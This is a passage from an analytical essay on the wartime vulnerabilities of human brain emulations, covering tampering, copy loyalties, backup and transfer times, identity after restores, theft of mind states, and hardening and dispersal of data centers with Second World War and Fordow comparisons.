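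Stored copies are fairly easy to protect against undetected tampering. An operator can compute a checksum, a short number derived from all the data in the file, and keep it somewhere safe. If anyone changes the file, a new checksum won't match the saved one. This doesn't work for a running emulation, because learning changes its synapses all the time. Comparing today's mind state with yesterday's would show an enormous number of differences, nearly all of them legitimate.

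The employer could instead test the emulation's work by restarting an earlier copy and giving both copies the same tasks, a comparison that is impossible with a human employee. Suppose that tampering has made an emulated engineer 10 percent less productive and that her output on similar tasks normally varies by about 30 percent. The employer would need more than 100 tasks from each copy to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If each task takes a subjective day, the test would last about three weeks at a speedup of five and require enough hardware to run a second emulation.

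Testing an emulation is much less useful against an intruder who wants it to make a single mistake in a single design. Its average performance would stay the same, and the mistake would look like any other. Reviewers who had not shared the emulation's computer would have to find the mistake in the design itself.

The danger depends on how well people understand emulated brains. Hanson expects them to manage only limited tweaks. If so, an enemy could not make an engineer disloyal by editing her synapses, just as her employer could not make her a genius that way. But making a brain work slightly worse takes much less knowledge, and people did it with alcohol for thousands of years before they knew about neurons.

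An owner who discovers tampering can restart the emulation from an untouched copy, but this erases everything the emulation has experienced since the copy was made. If she is a person, this is a serious thing to do to her. The tampering also casts doubt on her work. If it went unnoticed for six months in an emulation running at five times human speed, two and a half subjective years of research would be suspect. A rumor of tampering might raise similar doubts, and a ministry that no longer trusted its emulations would have to stop and check them all.

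### A workforce with one character

Copying one excellent specialist a hundred times also copies her weaknesses and loyalties. Savalia's data centers disconnected from the grid together because they shared a design, and copies of one person could fail together for the same reason. They would share blind spots and tend to believe the same lies and resent the same orders.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a one percent chance of winning over any given specialist. In a laboratory of a hundred different people, it can expect to recruit one. It has about a 63 percent chance of recruiting at least one and almost no chance of recruiting everybody. In a laboratory of a hundred copies who all react alike, the expected number of recruits is also one, but there is a 99 percent chance that the service recruits nobody and a one percent chance that it recruits the whole staff.

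Los Alamos, where the United States built the first atomic bombs, employed both Klaus Fuchs and Joseph Rotblat in 1944. Fuchs was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Rotblat left on grounds of conscience after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. The laboratory was able to continue its work because each man was one physicist among many. If its director had been able to copy people, he might well have copied Fuchs for his ability, and so filled the laboratory with spies.

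A refusal like Rotblat's could stop a workforce of copies without any enemy action. If one copy concludes that the weapon is wrong, she may persuade the others, because they share her values and much of her evidence, and she knows exactly how to put the argument to them. The copies could also strike for better treatment, and the ministry could not replace them with more copies of the same person.

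Because the workers are copies of one person, a thief who obtained a single mind state would learn about all of them, which a spy could not do by studying one ordinary scientist. The thief could question the stolen copy for as long as he liked and find out what she fears and whom she trusts.

Copies have some security advantages. Investigators could spend years checking the backgrounds of five people instead of a few months checking each of five hundred, and the owner could test one copy's honesty and learn something about the rest. After several subjective years on different projects, the copies might also disagree as much as siblings do, though they would still share a childhood and what they learned from it.

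Copying several people instead of one reduces the danger considerably. With five unrelated originals and 20 copies of each, the chance that the foreign service turns at least one group rises to about five percent, but it would then usually control only a fifth of the workforce, and the other four groups might notice. However, the fifth-best candidate is presumably not as good as the best, and a state in a hurry may not want to wait for five brain scans.

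## What backups save and what they do not

Any state that scans specialists will want to keep copies of their mind states somewhere safe. A bomb that kills a human engineer destroys her mind, her memories of the past week and her brain all at once. If an attack destroys the computers running an emulation, a copy in a distant vault preserves the mind and its memories up to the time the operator made the copy, but the operator still has to replace the computers.

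Suppose a ministry runs a hundred emulations on its only large campus and keeps a copy of each, made that morning, in a disused mine 500 km away. In the afternoon, missiles set the campus on fire and destroy every chip. All hundred minds survive in the copies, each missing only a few hours of calendar time, but their research has stopped. Restarting all of them would take two million H100s, and the ministry would have to wait for factories to make the chips and builders to house them. If an ally lends it enough machines for three emulations, it has to choose which three to run.

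The emulations in the mine would not notice the wait, because a stored mind state has no experiences. If the ministry restarted an engineer after two years, she would wake believing it was still the morning she was backed up, even though her country might have lost the war in the meantime.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022), a paper on the ethics of creating emulations, uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. On this definition, one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs for a good life, only the other can provide it, and the other is free to refuse. The engineer is vulnerable to the ministry in this sense, because she needs a computer, only the ministry can give her one, and it can refuse. Chomanski adds that a person becomes less vulnerable as the number of independent suppliers grows. The engineer would therefore be safer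 if several governments or companies held copies of her and had hardware to run them, but a weapons ministry would be reluctant to give them copies.

The copies also have to work. A checksum can't show that the operator saved the whole brain correctly. The only full test is to start the copy and talk to it, and the tester then has to switch off somebody who has just woken up. At $40,000 an hour, a ten-minute conversation costs about $6,700.

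### How long it takes to copy a mind

At four petabytes, the middle of the earlier estimate, sending one mind state over a link that carries a terabit (a trillion bits) a second takes

4 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹² bits per second = 32,000 seconds,

or about nine hours. A hundred emulations sharing the link would need 37 days. An emulation trimmed to fit on 20,000 H100s would have at most 1.6 petabytes to send and would need about three and a half hours.

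The operator pauses the emulation while every server writes the contents of its chips' memory to its own drives, which should take under a minute. The emulation then resumes, and the network sends the frozen copy. Sending the data directly from the running emulation would record the last synapses nine hours after the first, so the copy wouldn't match the brain's state at any one time. The copy on the drives is enough to protect an emulation from a power cut, but it would be destroyed if the building burned down.

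If the enemy strikes just before the next backup, an emulation loses the most:

greatest loss of subjective time = backup interval × speedup.

| Backup interval | Greatest loss at a speedup of 5 | Greatest loss at a speedup of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 5 minutes | 17 hours |
| One hour | 5 hours | 42 days |
| One day | 5 days | 2.7 years |
| One week | 35 days | 19 years |

These figures assume that a copy reaches the vault instantly. If it takes nine hours to arrive, an emulation with a daily backup and a speedup of 5 can lose almost seven subjective days. At a speedup of 1,000, the transfer alone takes a subjective year, so hourly backups would be pointless without a much faster link or much smaller files.

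Hanson describes an archive copy every five subjective minutes, which at a speedup of 5 means one every calendar minute. Sending each copy off site in full would take a link of more than 500 terabits a second for every emulation. He is describing a richer economy with better hardware. The first owner of an emulation workforce could save that often only by using drives in the same building or by sending only the changes off site.

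Ordinary backup software already sends only the data that has changed, but nobody knows how much of an emulated brain would change in a day. The electrical state of its neurons changes constantly, but an operator could probably leave that out of the backup. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until all measurable electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients still wake with their old memories. The lasting changes are in the synapses. If they affected one percent of the data each day, the operator would have to send 40 terabytes, which takes about five minutes. If nearly every synapse changed slightly, sending only the changes would require almost as much data as a full backup.

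Operators could also record everything the emulation sees and hears, keep the recording off site, and play it to the last full backup after an attack. Databases recover from crashes in much the same way. However, the program would have to produce exactly the same result from the same inputs, which is hard to guarantee when thousands of chips exchange signals. Replaying five subjective days at a speedup of 5 would also take another day of computer time, costing about $960,000, and the emulation would live through those days a second time without knowing it.

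A van may be the best way to move full copies to the vault. Four petabytes fit on 33 of the 122-terabyte solid-state drives on sale in 2025, and the drives fit in a suitcase. A courier who takes three hours to reach the vault moves the data at about three terabits a second, not counting the time to fill the drives. The van could carry copies of all hundred minds on the same trip.

Storage is cheap compared with computing. At about $20 per terabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, storing one mind state for a month costs $80,000, the same as running it for two hours. A cautious owner would want many old copies, in case somebody discovers tampering months later. But 365 daily copies, each stored in full, cost $29 million a month, as much as running the emulation around the clock. Keeping a week of daily copies, a month of weekly ones and a year of monthly ones would cost about 6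 percent of that.

### Half an hour's warning

A missile fired from another continent takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive. The emulations at the target would have two and a half subjective hours to prepare at a speedup of 5, and about 21 subjective days at a speedup of 1,000.

In three weeks, the emulations in a research group could finish calculations, write up half-formed ideas, argue about which projects their colleagues elsewhere should continue, and agree on who should have priority on the network. They could also send all their written work to safety, since a terabit link can transmit a million pages of plain text in about a fiftieth of a second.

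The emulations could not send themselves out in 30 minutes, because a terabit link carries only 225 terabytes in that time, less than 6 percent of one mind state. Sending one whole mind would take a link of about 18 terabits a second. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, the terabit link delivers a gigabit per subjective second, about as much as a good home connection, and sending a full copy of herself would take about a subjective year. If a hundred emulations shared the link equally, each could send 0.06 percent of her mind state, which might or might not cover what had changed since the last backup.

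Anything physical seems even slower to the emulations. A technician who left with a suitcase of drives as soon as the alarm sounded might get 30 km away, but his walk to the car would seem to them to take most of a day.

Emulations that keep running until the missile arrives would also add to their own losses, because they would form three weeks of memories that the vault doesn't have. The operator might do better to stop most of them immediately and leave a few running to deal with the emergency, provided the link has room for their latest changes. But an emulation might regard those three weeks as the last of her life and object strongly to losing them.

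Half an hour is also close to the most warning that a site could expect. A missile from a submarine near the coast may arrive in about ten minutes, and a saboteur would give no warning. False alarms would also interrupt work. A group that stopped work for every 30-minute alert would lose three weeks of subjective time per alert at a speedup of 1,000, or an afternoon at the speeds 2026 hardware allows.

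### Whether the interrupted copy dies

Suppose a strike destroys the campus and the ministry restarts everyone from backups five subjective days old. Hanson expects emulations to take this calmly, because in his scenario they do something similar every day. An emulation starts a copy of herself, called a spur, which does a task that may take an hour and then ends. Hanson thinks spurs would do most of the work. When a spur is due to end, an emulation would ask "Do I want to remember this?" rather than whether somebody is about to die, and by that reasoning the strike has made a hundred people forget a working week.

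*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, quotes a passage in which he writes that erasing every copy of a trained emulation might be a great loss, but deleting a copy made a few hours ago would usually be a small one. The reviewer's only response is "Really?"

To see the reason for that doubt, suppose the ministry restarts an engineer's backup at a second site an hour before the missile lands, so that two of her are running and can talk by phone. The engineer at the target has five days of memories that the other lacks, and she will stop running in an hour. It would be strange to tell her that she will only forget those five days, since the engineer who carries on never knew them. If the missile kills her in this case, it is hard to see how starting the backup after the explosion instead would save her.

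Hanson's emulations could reply, without contradiction, that the engineer at the target is one branch of a person who has another branch, and that the person survives as long as any branch does. Someone who had ended thousands of spurs might sincerely feel this way. But a spur remembers agreeing to the arrangement and knows roughly when it will end, while the engineer never agreed to anything like it. Even if the two endings are the same in terms of identity, the spur's consent makes a large moral difference.

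How much time is lost may matter too. Hanson says it isn't clear whether identity fades gradually or breaks at some point as two copies grow apart. If it fades gradually, losing five minutes is trivial, losing five days is unpleasant, and losing the 19 years in the table's last row comes close to dying. The owner could then make an attack less harmful by saving more often. But if every running copy is a separate person, the strike kills a hundred people whether the backups in the mine are a minute old or a year old.

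The two views also differ on which building matters more. If an emulation survives through her backups, it is the mine. Destroying the stored copies wouldn't interrupt anyone, but a later strike on the campus would then permanently kill a hundred people. If each running copy is a person in her own right, the campus matters more, because the lives at risk are there and the copies in the mine are closer to a plan for replacing those people.

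A ministry that accepted Hanson's view might see little wrong with housing its emulations in an exposed building, since each would lose a few days at worst. But it would still need the emulations to agree. Those who believed that a strike would kill them would have reason to be afraid, and might demand a safer site or refuse to work. The ministry could try to scan only people who shared Hanson's view, but what a person believes about copies before being scanned is weak evidence of how the emulation will feel during an air raid.

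### The theft of mind states

Every extra copy is also one more thing to steal. Suppose that in a war the enemy has a 10 percent chance of destroying any given vault, and its spies have a 1 percent chance of copying the contents. With one vault, the chance of losing everything is 10 percent. With three, it falls to 0.1 percent if the vaults fail independently, while the chance of at least one theft rises to about 3 percent. Seven more vaults would reduce an already tiny chance of total loss but raise the chance of theft to almost 10 percent. An enemy who finds one vault may well find the others, so the extra vaults protect less than this calculation implies. The risk of theft is still a reason to keep the number of vaults low.

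Stealing a mind state leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. Even if the owner does, the theft can't be undone. A bank can change a stolen password in minutes, but an emulated person can't make a stolen copy useless by changing her own memories or character.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, warned that an emulation who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves. That is impossible on 2026 hardware, because the world's AI chips could run only about 2,000 emulations. But a rival government could gain a lot from far fewer. Alibaba's Zhangbei site alone has enough chips to run six, so a thief who also had the emulation software could put six stolen emulations of weapons designers to work there. Without anyone firing a missile, a state that had been two years ahead would lose at least part of its lead as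 soon as they started.

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) makes the more general point that an emulation's body is not self-contained, so anybody with access to the system can erase or change her, and illicit copying may leave no trace. Chomanski explores this vulnerability by imagining a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects. The child will have an implant that lets Balthasar alter its personality or kill it at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world can be relied on to act justly, but must refuse if people there are cruel and selfish. He concludes that creating emulations is acceptable only if institutions can restrain those who have such power over them. Domestic laws and inspectors do not restrain a foreign intelligence service that has a stolen copy.

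Encryption protects stored copies well. Without the key, a thief who robs the mine has only four petabytes of meaningless data. But if the owner loses the key, the mind is lost too, so somebody has to keep the key safe through the same war. The ministry could split it so that any three of five officials can reconstruct it. One traitor could not then use the key alone, and it would survive the deaths of two officials. A running emulation is harder to protect, because the chips normally have to work on her data in readable form, and an intruder at the campus could steal it in that form.

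The size of a mind state also helps protect it from theft. Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, a thief would need 37 days to copy one, and an administrator who watched outgoing traffic would have a good chance of noticing. This protection conflicts with the need for backups. A terabit link that lets the owner send a mind to safety in nine hours also lets an intruder who controls the link steal one in the same time, and a courier carrying a backup in a suitcase could steal it.

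In his 1994 article, Hanson imagined emulations with physical bodies whose "skulls" would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. A data center could similarly erase its memory when it detected an intruder. If a recent backup existed elsewhere, the emulations would lose only their experiences since that backup. But an enemy who only wanted to stop the work could trigger the erasure on purpose.

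### Why computer security decides how safe emulation is

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) link the danger of brain emulation to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. They expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computing time, but more likely to destabilize relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. This is presumably because a stolen mind needs somewhere to run. A group that stole both the mind and the computing time would have a skilled workforce without having to scan anyone or build anything.

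At first, stealing enough computing time to run an emulation would be very hard. Its chips have to exchange signals too often for a thief to use scattered, hijacked home computers. He would have to take over a large part of one data center, and its owner would notice the loss of $40,000 worth of computing an hour. After 20 years of hardware progress, an emulation might need only 250 kilowatts, and he could hide it much more easily among a big cloud company's ordinary workloads. This fits another of the paper's conclusions, that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

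A hostile government has less need to steal computing time because it can buy chips. A government worried about its rivals therefore has more reason to secure the mind states and software than to secure spare computers elsewhere.

Eckersley and Sandberg also consider whether scientists should publish their emulation methods. They think openness would make emulation safer if owners can secure the computers it runs on, and possibly more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favor open research because they see some reason to think that computers can be secured. A defense ministry would probably disagree even if it shared their optimism, because once the software is public, a rival that steals a mind state needs only the hardware to run it. If the ministry kept its software secret, the rival would have to steal that too.

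In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion of the paper on a science-fiction forum, one contributor suspected that if advanced AI came before emulations, it would find them fairly easy to hack. Advanced AI now does look likely to come first. Defenders could also use AI to look for flaws, and might find most of them before attackers did. But repairing a flaw would not undo the theft of a mind state that had already been copied.

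## Hardening, dispersal and spare capacity

Even if backups preserve every emulated researcher, their research can stop until the owner finds computers to restart them on. The fourth premise, that recovery is slow, is therefore true only if finding those computers takes a long time. An owner who expects an attack can prepare in several ways. Hardening makes a site more difficult to damage, so fewer attacks succeed. Dispersal spreads the workforce over many sites, so each successful attack stops fewer emulations. Spare capacity is hardware elsewhere on which the stopped emulations can resume work.

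| Attack | Hardening | Dispersal | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few drones or missiles | Fewer of them hit anything vital | Each hit stops fewer emulations | The stopped ones restart elsewhere |
| Months of repeated strikes | Each hit costs the enemy more | Helps if repairs keep pace | Runs out if the enemy finds the spare sites |
| A regional blackout | The site's own generators keep it running | Helps only across separate grids | Helps only on a separate grid |
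| Tampering by an insider | Little help | Limits the damage to one site, unless sites share software | Offers clean machines for old copies |
| Theft of mind states | Guards and screening help | More places to steal from | More places to steal from |

### The cost of burying a data center

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. A state might therefore build underground. The paper estimates that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, some of which could otherwise be spent on chips. Saboteurs could strike during the long construction, and hackers and disloyal staff would remain a danger afterward.

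The paper also warns that enlarging the site to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult. At the recent pace of one doubling every seven months, the largest AI data centers grow tenfold in under two years, so a bunker could be too small before it was finished. This matters more to a company training ever larger AI models than to a ministry that wants a hundred emulations. The ministry could replace old chips with more efficient ones in the same halls, using the same power and cooling.

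The paper gives no calculation for these estimates, and high costs would support its case for agreements not to fortify data centers. But the experience of the German aircraft maker Messerschmitt in the Second World War also suggests that fortification is expensive. Messerschmitt built one factory in a forest and another underground, and later compared them for American investigators, who published the figures in the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). The forest factory took two months to build and cost 700,000 marks. The underground one was still unfinished after ten months and had cost about 4.1 million marks, which was 13 times as much per square foot of working space. But it lost no time to air raids, while the forest factory lost 50 hours a month.

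### Why a gigawatt of heat is hard to bury

A buried data center has to get its heat to the surface, because rock conducts heat too slowly to carry away a gigawatt.

If the halls were cooled with air that warms by 20°C on its way through, removing a gigawatt of heat would take about 41,000 cubic meters of air a second. Even at ten meters a second, a strong wind, the exhaust openings would need a total area of more than half a soccer field, and the intakes would need as much again. With water that warms by 10°C, 24 cubic meters a second would be enough, and that fits through a pipe a little over three meters wide. But that is the flow of a small river, and the site would need a source for it and a place to discharge it. Cooling towers need less water because they evaporate it, but they stand in the open and would release about 36,000 tons of vapor a day.

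An enemy could find the warm water or vapor with an infrared camera on a satellite, then attack the pipes, pumps and towers without trying to reach the chips. The owner could bury an emergency reservoir, but it would need to hold a million cubic meters of water, about 400 Olympic pools, to absorb one day's heat while warming by 20°C.

Smaller sites are much easier to protect. The Lefdal Mine data center in Norway already operates in a former mine and is cooled with water from a fjord. A bunker for a single 28-megawatt emulation would need about 12 Olympic pools of water to run for a day if its outside cooling were destroyed. A ministry could protect its three or four most important emulations this way, but it could hardly protect all hundred.

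The vault for stored copies is the easiest part to bury, since drives that nobody is reading give off almost no heat.

### What the bombing of Fordow showed

In June 2025 the United States attacked Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. Israel had been bombing Iran's nuclear sites for more than a week and controlled the air, but it had no bomb that could reach that deep, according to *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States had such a bomb, the GBU-57, but had never used it in combat. It sent more than 125 aircraft, including seven B-2 bombers, and dropped 14 of these bombs on two targets, according to CSIS's *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran’s Nuclear Ambitions*.

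Twelve of the bombs fell on Fordow's ventilation shafts, in two groups of six. According to Iran International, a Defense Department official told The New York Times that the bombs probably did not break into the halls. The plan relied on shock waves, pressure and fire traveling down the shafts. How well that worked depends on details outsiders don't know, such as whether the shafts run straight or zigzag.

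Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was nevertheless confident that the centrifuges had stopped working, "simply because of the vibration" (Washington Examiner's *Centrifuges at Iran’s Fordow ‘no longer operational,’ Grossi says*). A centrifuge rotor spins about a thousand times a second, so a jolt can wreck it. Computer chips have no moving parts, and engineers know how to cushion equipment against shock. The buildings in the American command center inside Cheyenne Mountain, for example, sit on more than 1,300 steel springs. The racks in a buried data center might therefore survive an attack that ruined centrifuges.

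The shafts are the more worrying part of the comparison. Centrifuges use little electricity, so Fordow had far less heat to remove than an emulation site would, but its ventilation shafts still gave the attacker a target. If the same bombs blocked the cooling of a gigawatt site, the operator would have to shut it down within minutes, even if every chip was intact. The outage would last until crews could clear the shafts and replace the pumps.

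Fordow gives little help with that. Wells, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Iran Update June 29 2025*, describe satellite images of heavy equipment beside the craters within a week, perhaps filling them in and taking samples. Assessments of the overall damage to Iran's nuclear program varied from months to many years:

- Early intelligence assessments suggested a setback of only months, as Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, reports. Grossi likewise said that Iran could resume enrichment in a matter of months.
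- Israel's atomic energy commission said that Fordow was inoperable and that the combined attacks had set back Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons by many years, according to Fox News' *IAEA director*.

The estimates partly measure different things, because a country can resume enrichment somewhere else while Fordow stays shut. Five months after the attack, nobody outside Iran knew how many centrifuges it had built before the war but never installed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025). This spare capacity could matter more to Iran's recovery than the condition of the halls at Fordow. As of November 19, 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

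Concealment may have served Iran better than depth. That same month, the IAEA said it did not know exactly where an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan was or whether it held any nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). The owner of a gigawatt data center could not hope to keep its location secret.

Burial greatly reduced the number of countries that could attack Fordow. Israel could not do it alone, and Iran has no weapon that could do the same to a deep American site. A deep bunker with protected cooling could be enough against a rival that has only drones and ordinary missiles. If the United States attacked, the bunker would probably protect the hardware better than it would keep the emulations working.

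### Air defense and the site's own supplies

Air defense raises the number of weapons an attacker has to launch. If the defenders shoot down 90 percent, the attacker needs ten weapons for each hit, and at 99 percent it needs a hundred. A Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, so even at 99 percent a hit would cost a few million, which is little compared with a campus worth tens of billions. The attacker may still run short of drones or launch crews. In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (2026), Natalie Balents, a former State Department official, writes that the Pentagon has not yet fully extended the thinking behind Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense, to AI data centers.

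Defenses that inflict heavy losses can also gain time for repairs. On October 14, 1943, American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt for the second time and lost 62 of 228 aircraft. *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, the official summary of the US Strategic Bombing Survey, reports that the bombers then stayed away for four months, which the Germans used to rebuild and disperse the industry. An attacker using unmanned drones would have less reason to stop, because it would lose no aircrew.

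The synthetic oil plant at Leuna had the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe, plus an effective smoke screen. After the first attack, in May 1944, several thousand workers had it partly running again in about ten days. Bombers attacked Leuna 22 times in all, and from the first attack to the end of the war the plant averaged 9 percent of its capacity. This took 6,552 bomber flights and more than 18,000 tons of bombs, because most of the bombs missed. An enemy with accurate modern weapons could keep a single large site closed with far less effort.

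A hardened building is of little use if its supplies are exposed. The engine maker Daimler-Benz moved part of a factory into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where the electricity failed whenever bombs damaged the local power plants. In March 1945, bombers attacking a nearby railway bridge cut the power cables and damaged the water plant and the access road, while inside the mine only a few rocks came loose. The managers concluded that working underground was "a hopeless undertaking" unless the factory had at least its own power and water. Generators, fuel and water tanks cost much less than a mine, so an emulation site should have them whether or not it is underground.

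### How much a dispersed workforce keeps

Suppose a state spreads its workforce evenly over *N* sites and an enemy disables *k* of them. The share still running is

1 − *k*/*N*.

Destroying three sites leaves 25 percent of a workforce spread evenly over four sites and 92.5 percent of one spread evenly over forty. If the state also wants everybody back at work, the surviving sites need spare hardware. To make up for the loss of *k* out of *N* sites, spare hardware spread evenly over all the sites beforehand must equal *k*/(*N* − *k*) of what the workforce normally uses.

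| Sites | Share running after three hits | Extra hardware needed to restart everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 300% |
| 10 | 70% | 43% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 8% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |

Dispersal therefore greatly reduces the spare capacity a state needs. The American Security Project describes the most cautious standard for a single data center as a complete duplicate of its power, cooling and AI hardware, which is also what the formula gives for two sites and one hit. A state with forty sites could survive three hits with one-twelfth as much extra hardware.

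In a long war, the speed of repairs matters as much as the number of sites. If the enemy disables *h* sites a month and each stays out of service for *r* months, about *h* × *r* sites are out at any time. With one hit a month and six-month repairs, a workforce spread across four sites would soon have none running, while one spread across forty would settle at 34 working sites, or 85 percent. If stockpiled chillers and transformers cut repairs to two weeks, the forty-site workforce would keep almost 99 percent of its sites running.

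The model assumes that each hit disables only one site. If forty sites get their power through four substations, ten to each, three hits on the substations leave 25 percent running, as if there were only four sites. The relevant number is therefore how many separate targets the enemy has to hit. Balents counts more than 300 data centers in three counties of Northern Virginia. A ministry that rented space in forty of them would still have all its emulations on the same regional grid, from which 1,500 megawatts of data centers disconnected at once in 2024. Distance between sites also doesn't help if they all depend on one supplier for cooling pumps or one program that manages the chips.

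Every site also has fixed costs, such as guards, generators and private fiber. If the whole workforce is worth *V*, each site has a fixed cost *F*, and the state expects *k* hits, its expected loss plus fixed costs come to

*k* × *V*/*N* + *N* × *F*,

which is lowest when *N* = √(*k* × *V*/*F*). For an invented example, take a workforce worth $100 billion, fixed costs of $300 million per site, and three hits. The best number of sites is about 32, with a combined cost of $19 billion. On four sites it would be $76 billion. Because of the square root, a state that expects four times as many hits should only double its number of sites.

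Emulations work together more slowly when their sites are farther apart, but this becomes a serious obstacle to dispersal only when they run around 1,000 times faster than human brains, because a team then has to fit within about 10 km. Forty buildings in such a small area would almost certainly share a power grid and an air defense system.

### How Germany dispersed its aircraft industry

Germany tried dispersal on a large scale, and the Allies examined the results after the war. In February 1944, after heavy raids on its aircraft factories, the German government ordered the whole industry to disperse. It planned to split 27 main plants into 729 small ones, but managed about 300, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey. The economist Horace Gilbert, who worked on the survey, gives 329 locations and says the move took place in March and April (Gilbert, in *The Air Offensive Against Germany*).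 The move was fast in large part because the Air Ministry had drawn up a plan in 1942, which military leaders and industrialists had resisted as too defensive and too costly.

German aircraft production rose despite the raids on the factories. The air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the raids began. According to Gilbert, output of single-engine fighters grew by 30 percent in March 1944 and had tripled by September. The increase was smaller when measured by weight, and it came largely from expansion plans that the industry had made before the raids.

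The investigators estimate that between July 1943 and December 1944, Germany could have built about 18,000 more aircraft than the 53,000 it reported building. They attribute roughly half the shortfall to bomb damage and half to dispersal and the resulting inefficiency, which means that dispersal reduced potential output by about an eighth. One industry leader thought that dispersal required 20 percent more workers. Factories also ran short of experienced managers and of tools for all the new branches. But the investigators think that without dispersal, the shortfall would probably have been at least as large.

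Dispersal also hid the industry. The Allies found none of the forest factories, and they predicted that Germany would build 22,440 aircraft in 1944, little more than half the true figure. Dispersal eventually failed because the small plants depended on railways and roads to bring the parts together, and the Allies bombed those too. By then, Germany was trying to concentrate production again in tunnels and huge concrete bunkers.

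The ball-bearing industry recovered in much the same way. About half of Germany's bearings came from around Schweinfurt. After the first raid, in August 1943, output there fell to 35 percent of its earlier level, but it was back to normal by autumn 1944. The official summary found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production. While the industry dispersed, factories had used up stocks and redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings.

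An emulation workforce would have some advantages over Germany's factories. Emulations would send each other documents instead of aircraft wings, so a few surviving cables could replace a railway network. A shortage of good managers would be less serious, since the state could run a copy of its best manager at each site for the cost of the hardware.

But Germany also had advantages that an emulation workforce would lack. Its aircraft factories had mostly worked a single shift, so they could replace much of the lost output by working longer hours. Emulations already work around the clock, as far as their need for rest allows, because their hardware is too expensive to leave idle. Heavy machine tools often survived when a factory collapsed, whereas electrical equipment was badly damaged, especially by fire, and a data center contains little else. German factories also drew on stocks of bearings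 when supplies were interrupted, but research has no stock of finished results to use during an outage.

The summary contrasts these industries with synthetic oil. Oil plants were too large and complicated to divide easily, so the Germans had to rebuild them in the same places, where the bombers found them again. As many as 350,000 men worked on repairs and new construction, but the Germans still lost most of the output. A gigawatt campus that its owner can't divide in time would probably be bombed repeatedly and lose most of its output, as the oil plant at Leuna did. However, a campus is easier to divide than an oil plant, because each emulation needs only its own 28 megawatts.

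### Taking over commercial data centers

A state that has lost its campus could order companies to hand over theirs. According to the American Security Project, only about 1 percent of data center capacity is available, and the government would still have to fill any vacant hall with computers. It would therefore have to displace other users' work. In wartime, a government could do this under emergency laws. A bill in Congress, H.R. 5927, would extend one of these, the Defense Production Act, to designated AI infrastructure projects.

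The best candidates for spare capacity are sites where companies train large AI models. They have tens of thousands of chips on a network that passes messages in a few microseconds, similar to what an emulation needs. In late 2025, a hundred emulations would have taken up four-fifths of the hardware at the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's count. By the end of 2026, they would need about a twentieth of the forecast world total, though much of that hardware is outside the United States or in smaller clusters.

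Switching a data center from AI programs to emulations could take about a week if the software is ready for that site. That seems a reasonable guess, but nobody has done it. The operators would stop the AI programs, couriers or cables would bring the mind states within hours or days, and technicians would then test everything. Without software prepared for the site, the switch could take many months. The largest site, at New Carlisle, uses chips designed by Amazon, which can't run a program written for Nvidia chips. A ministry should therefore adapt its software to each major type of chip beforehand and practice the move.

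Ordinary data centers are much less suitable. According to Vogt and Kollars, a conventional rack gets 5 to 15 kilowatts of power, while an AI rack can need more than 100. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a conventional rack could power only one, and a single emulation would need 2,500 racks. Those servers would draw about 25 megawatts, more than a traditional 20-megawatt data center can supply.

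The ministry could instead run the emulation on the ordinary servers already there. With a terabyte of memory each, 4,000 servers could hold a whole mind state, but they would run it about 15 times slower than a living brain, so a subjective working week would take months. Updating the neurons at human speed takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a strong server might manage 5 × 10¹² in practice, so reaching human speed would take some 60,000 servers. Their network would probably be fast enough for that, but many ordinary networks would be too slow to run the emulation at five times human speed.

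Taking over AI data centers would also reduce the amount of research AI could do, because each emulation would displace more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. A government already using AI for weapons research might decide to keep most of the emulations in the vault. The seized sites would also become more attractive targets, which is another reason to use many of them.

### Waiting for new chips and buildings

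If the state has no suitable site to seize, it has to replace what it lost. An advanced chip takes three to four months to fabricate, and packaging, testing and installation take more time. Even a customer at the front of the queue would wait about half a year for chips not yet in production.

A government that could claim a fifth of the world's new AI chips would have enough for a hundred emulations in five months. This assumes that the world total rises from 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026, as the forecast suggests. Factories would then be adding about two million a month, which is the number a hundred emulations would need. The government would have more trouble if the war cut it off from Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from.

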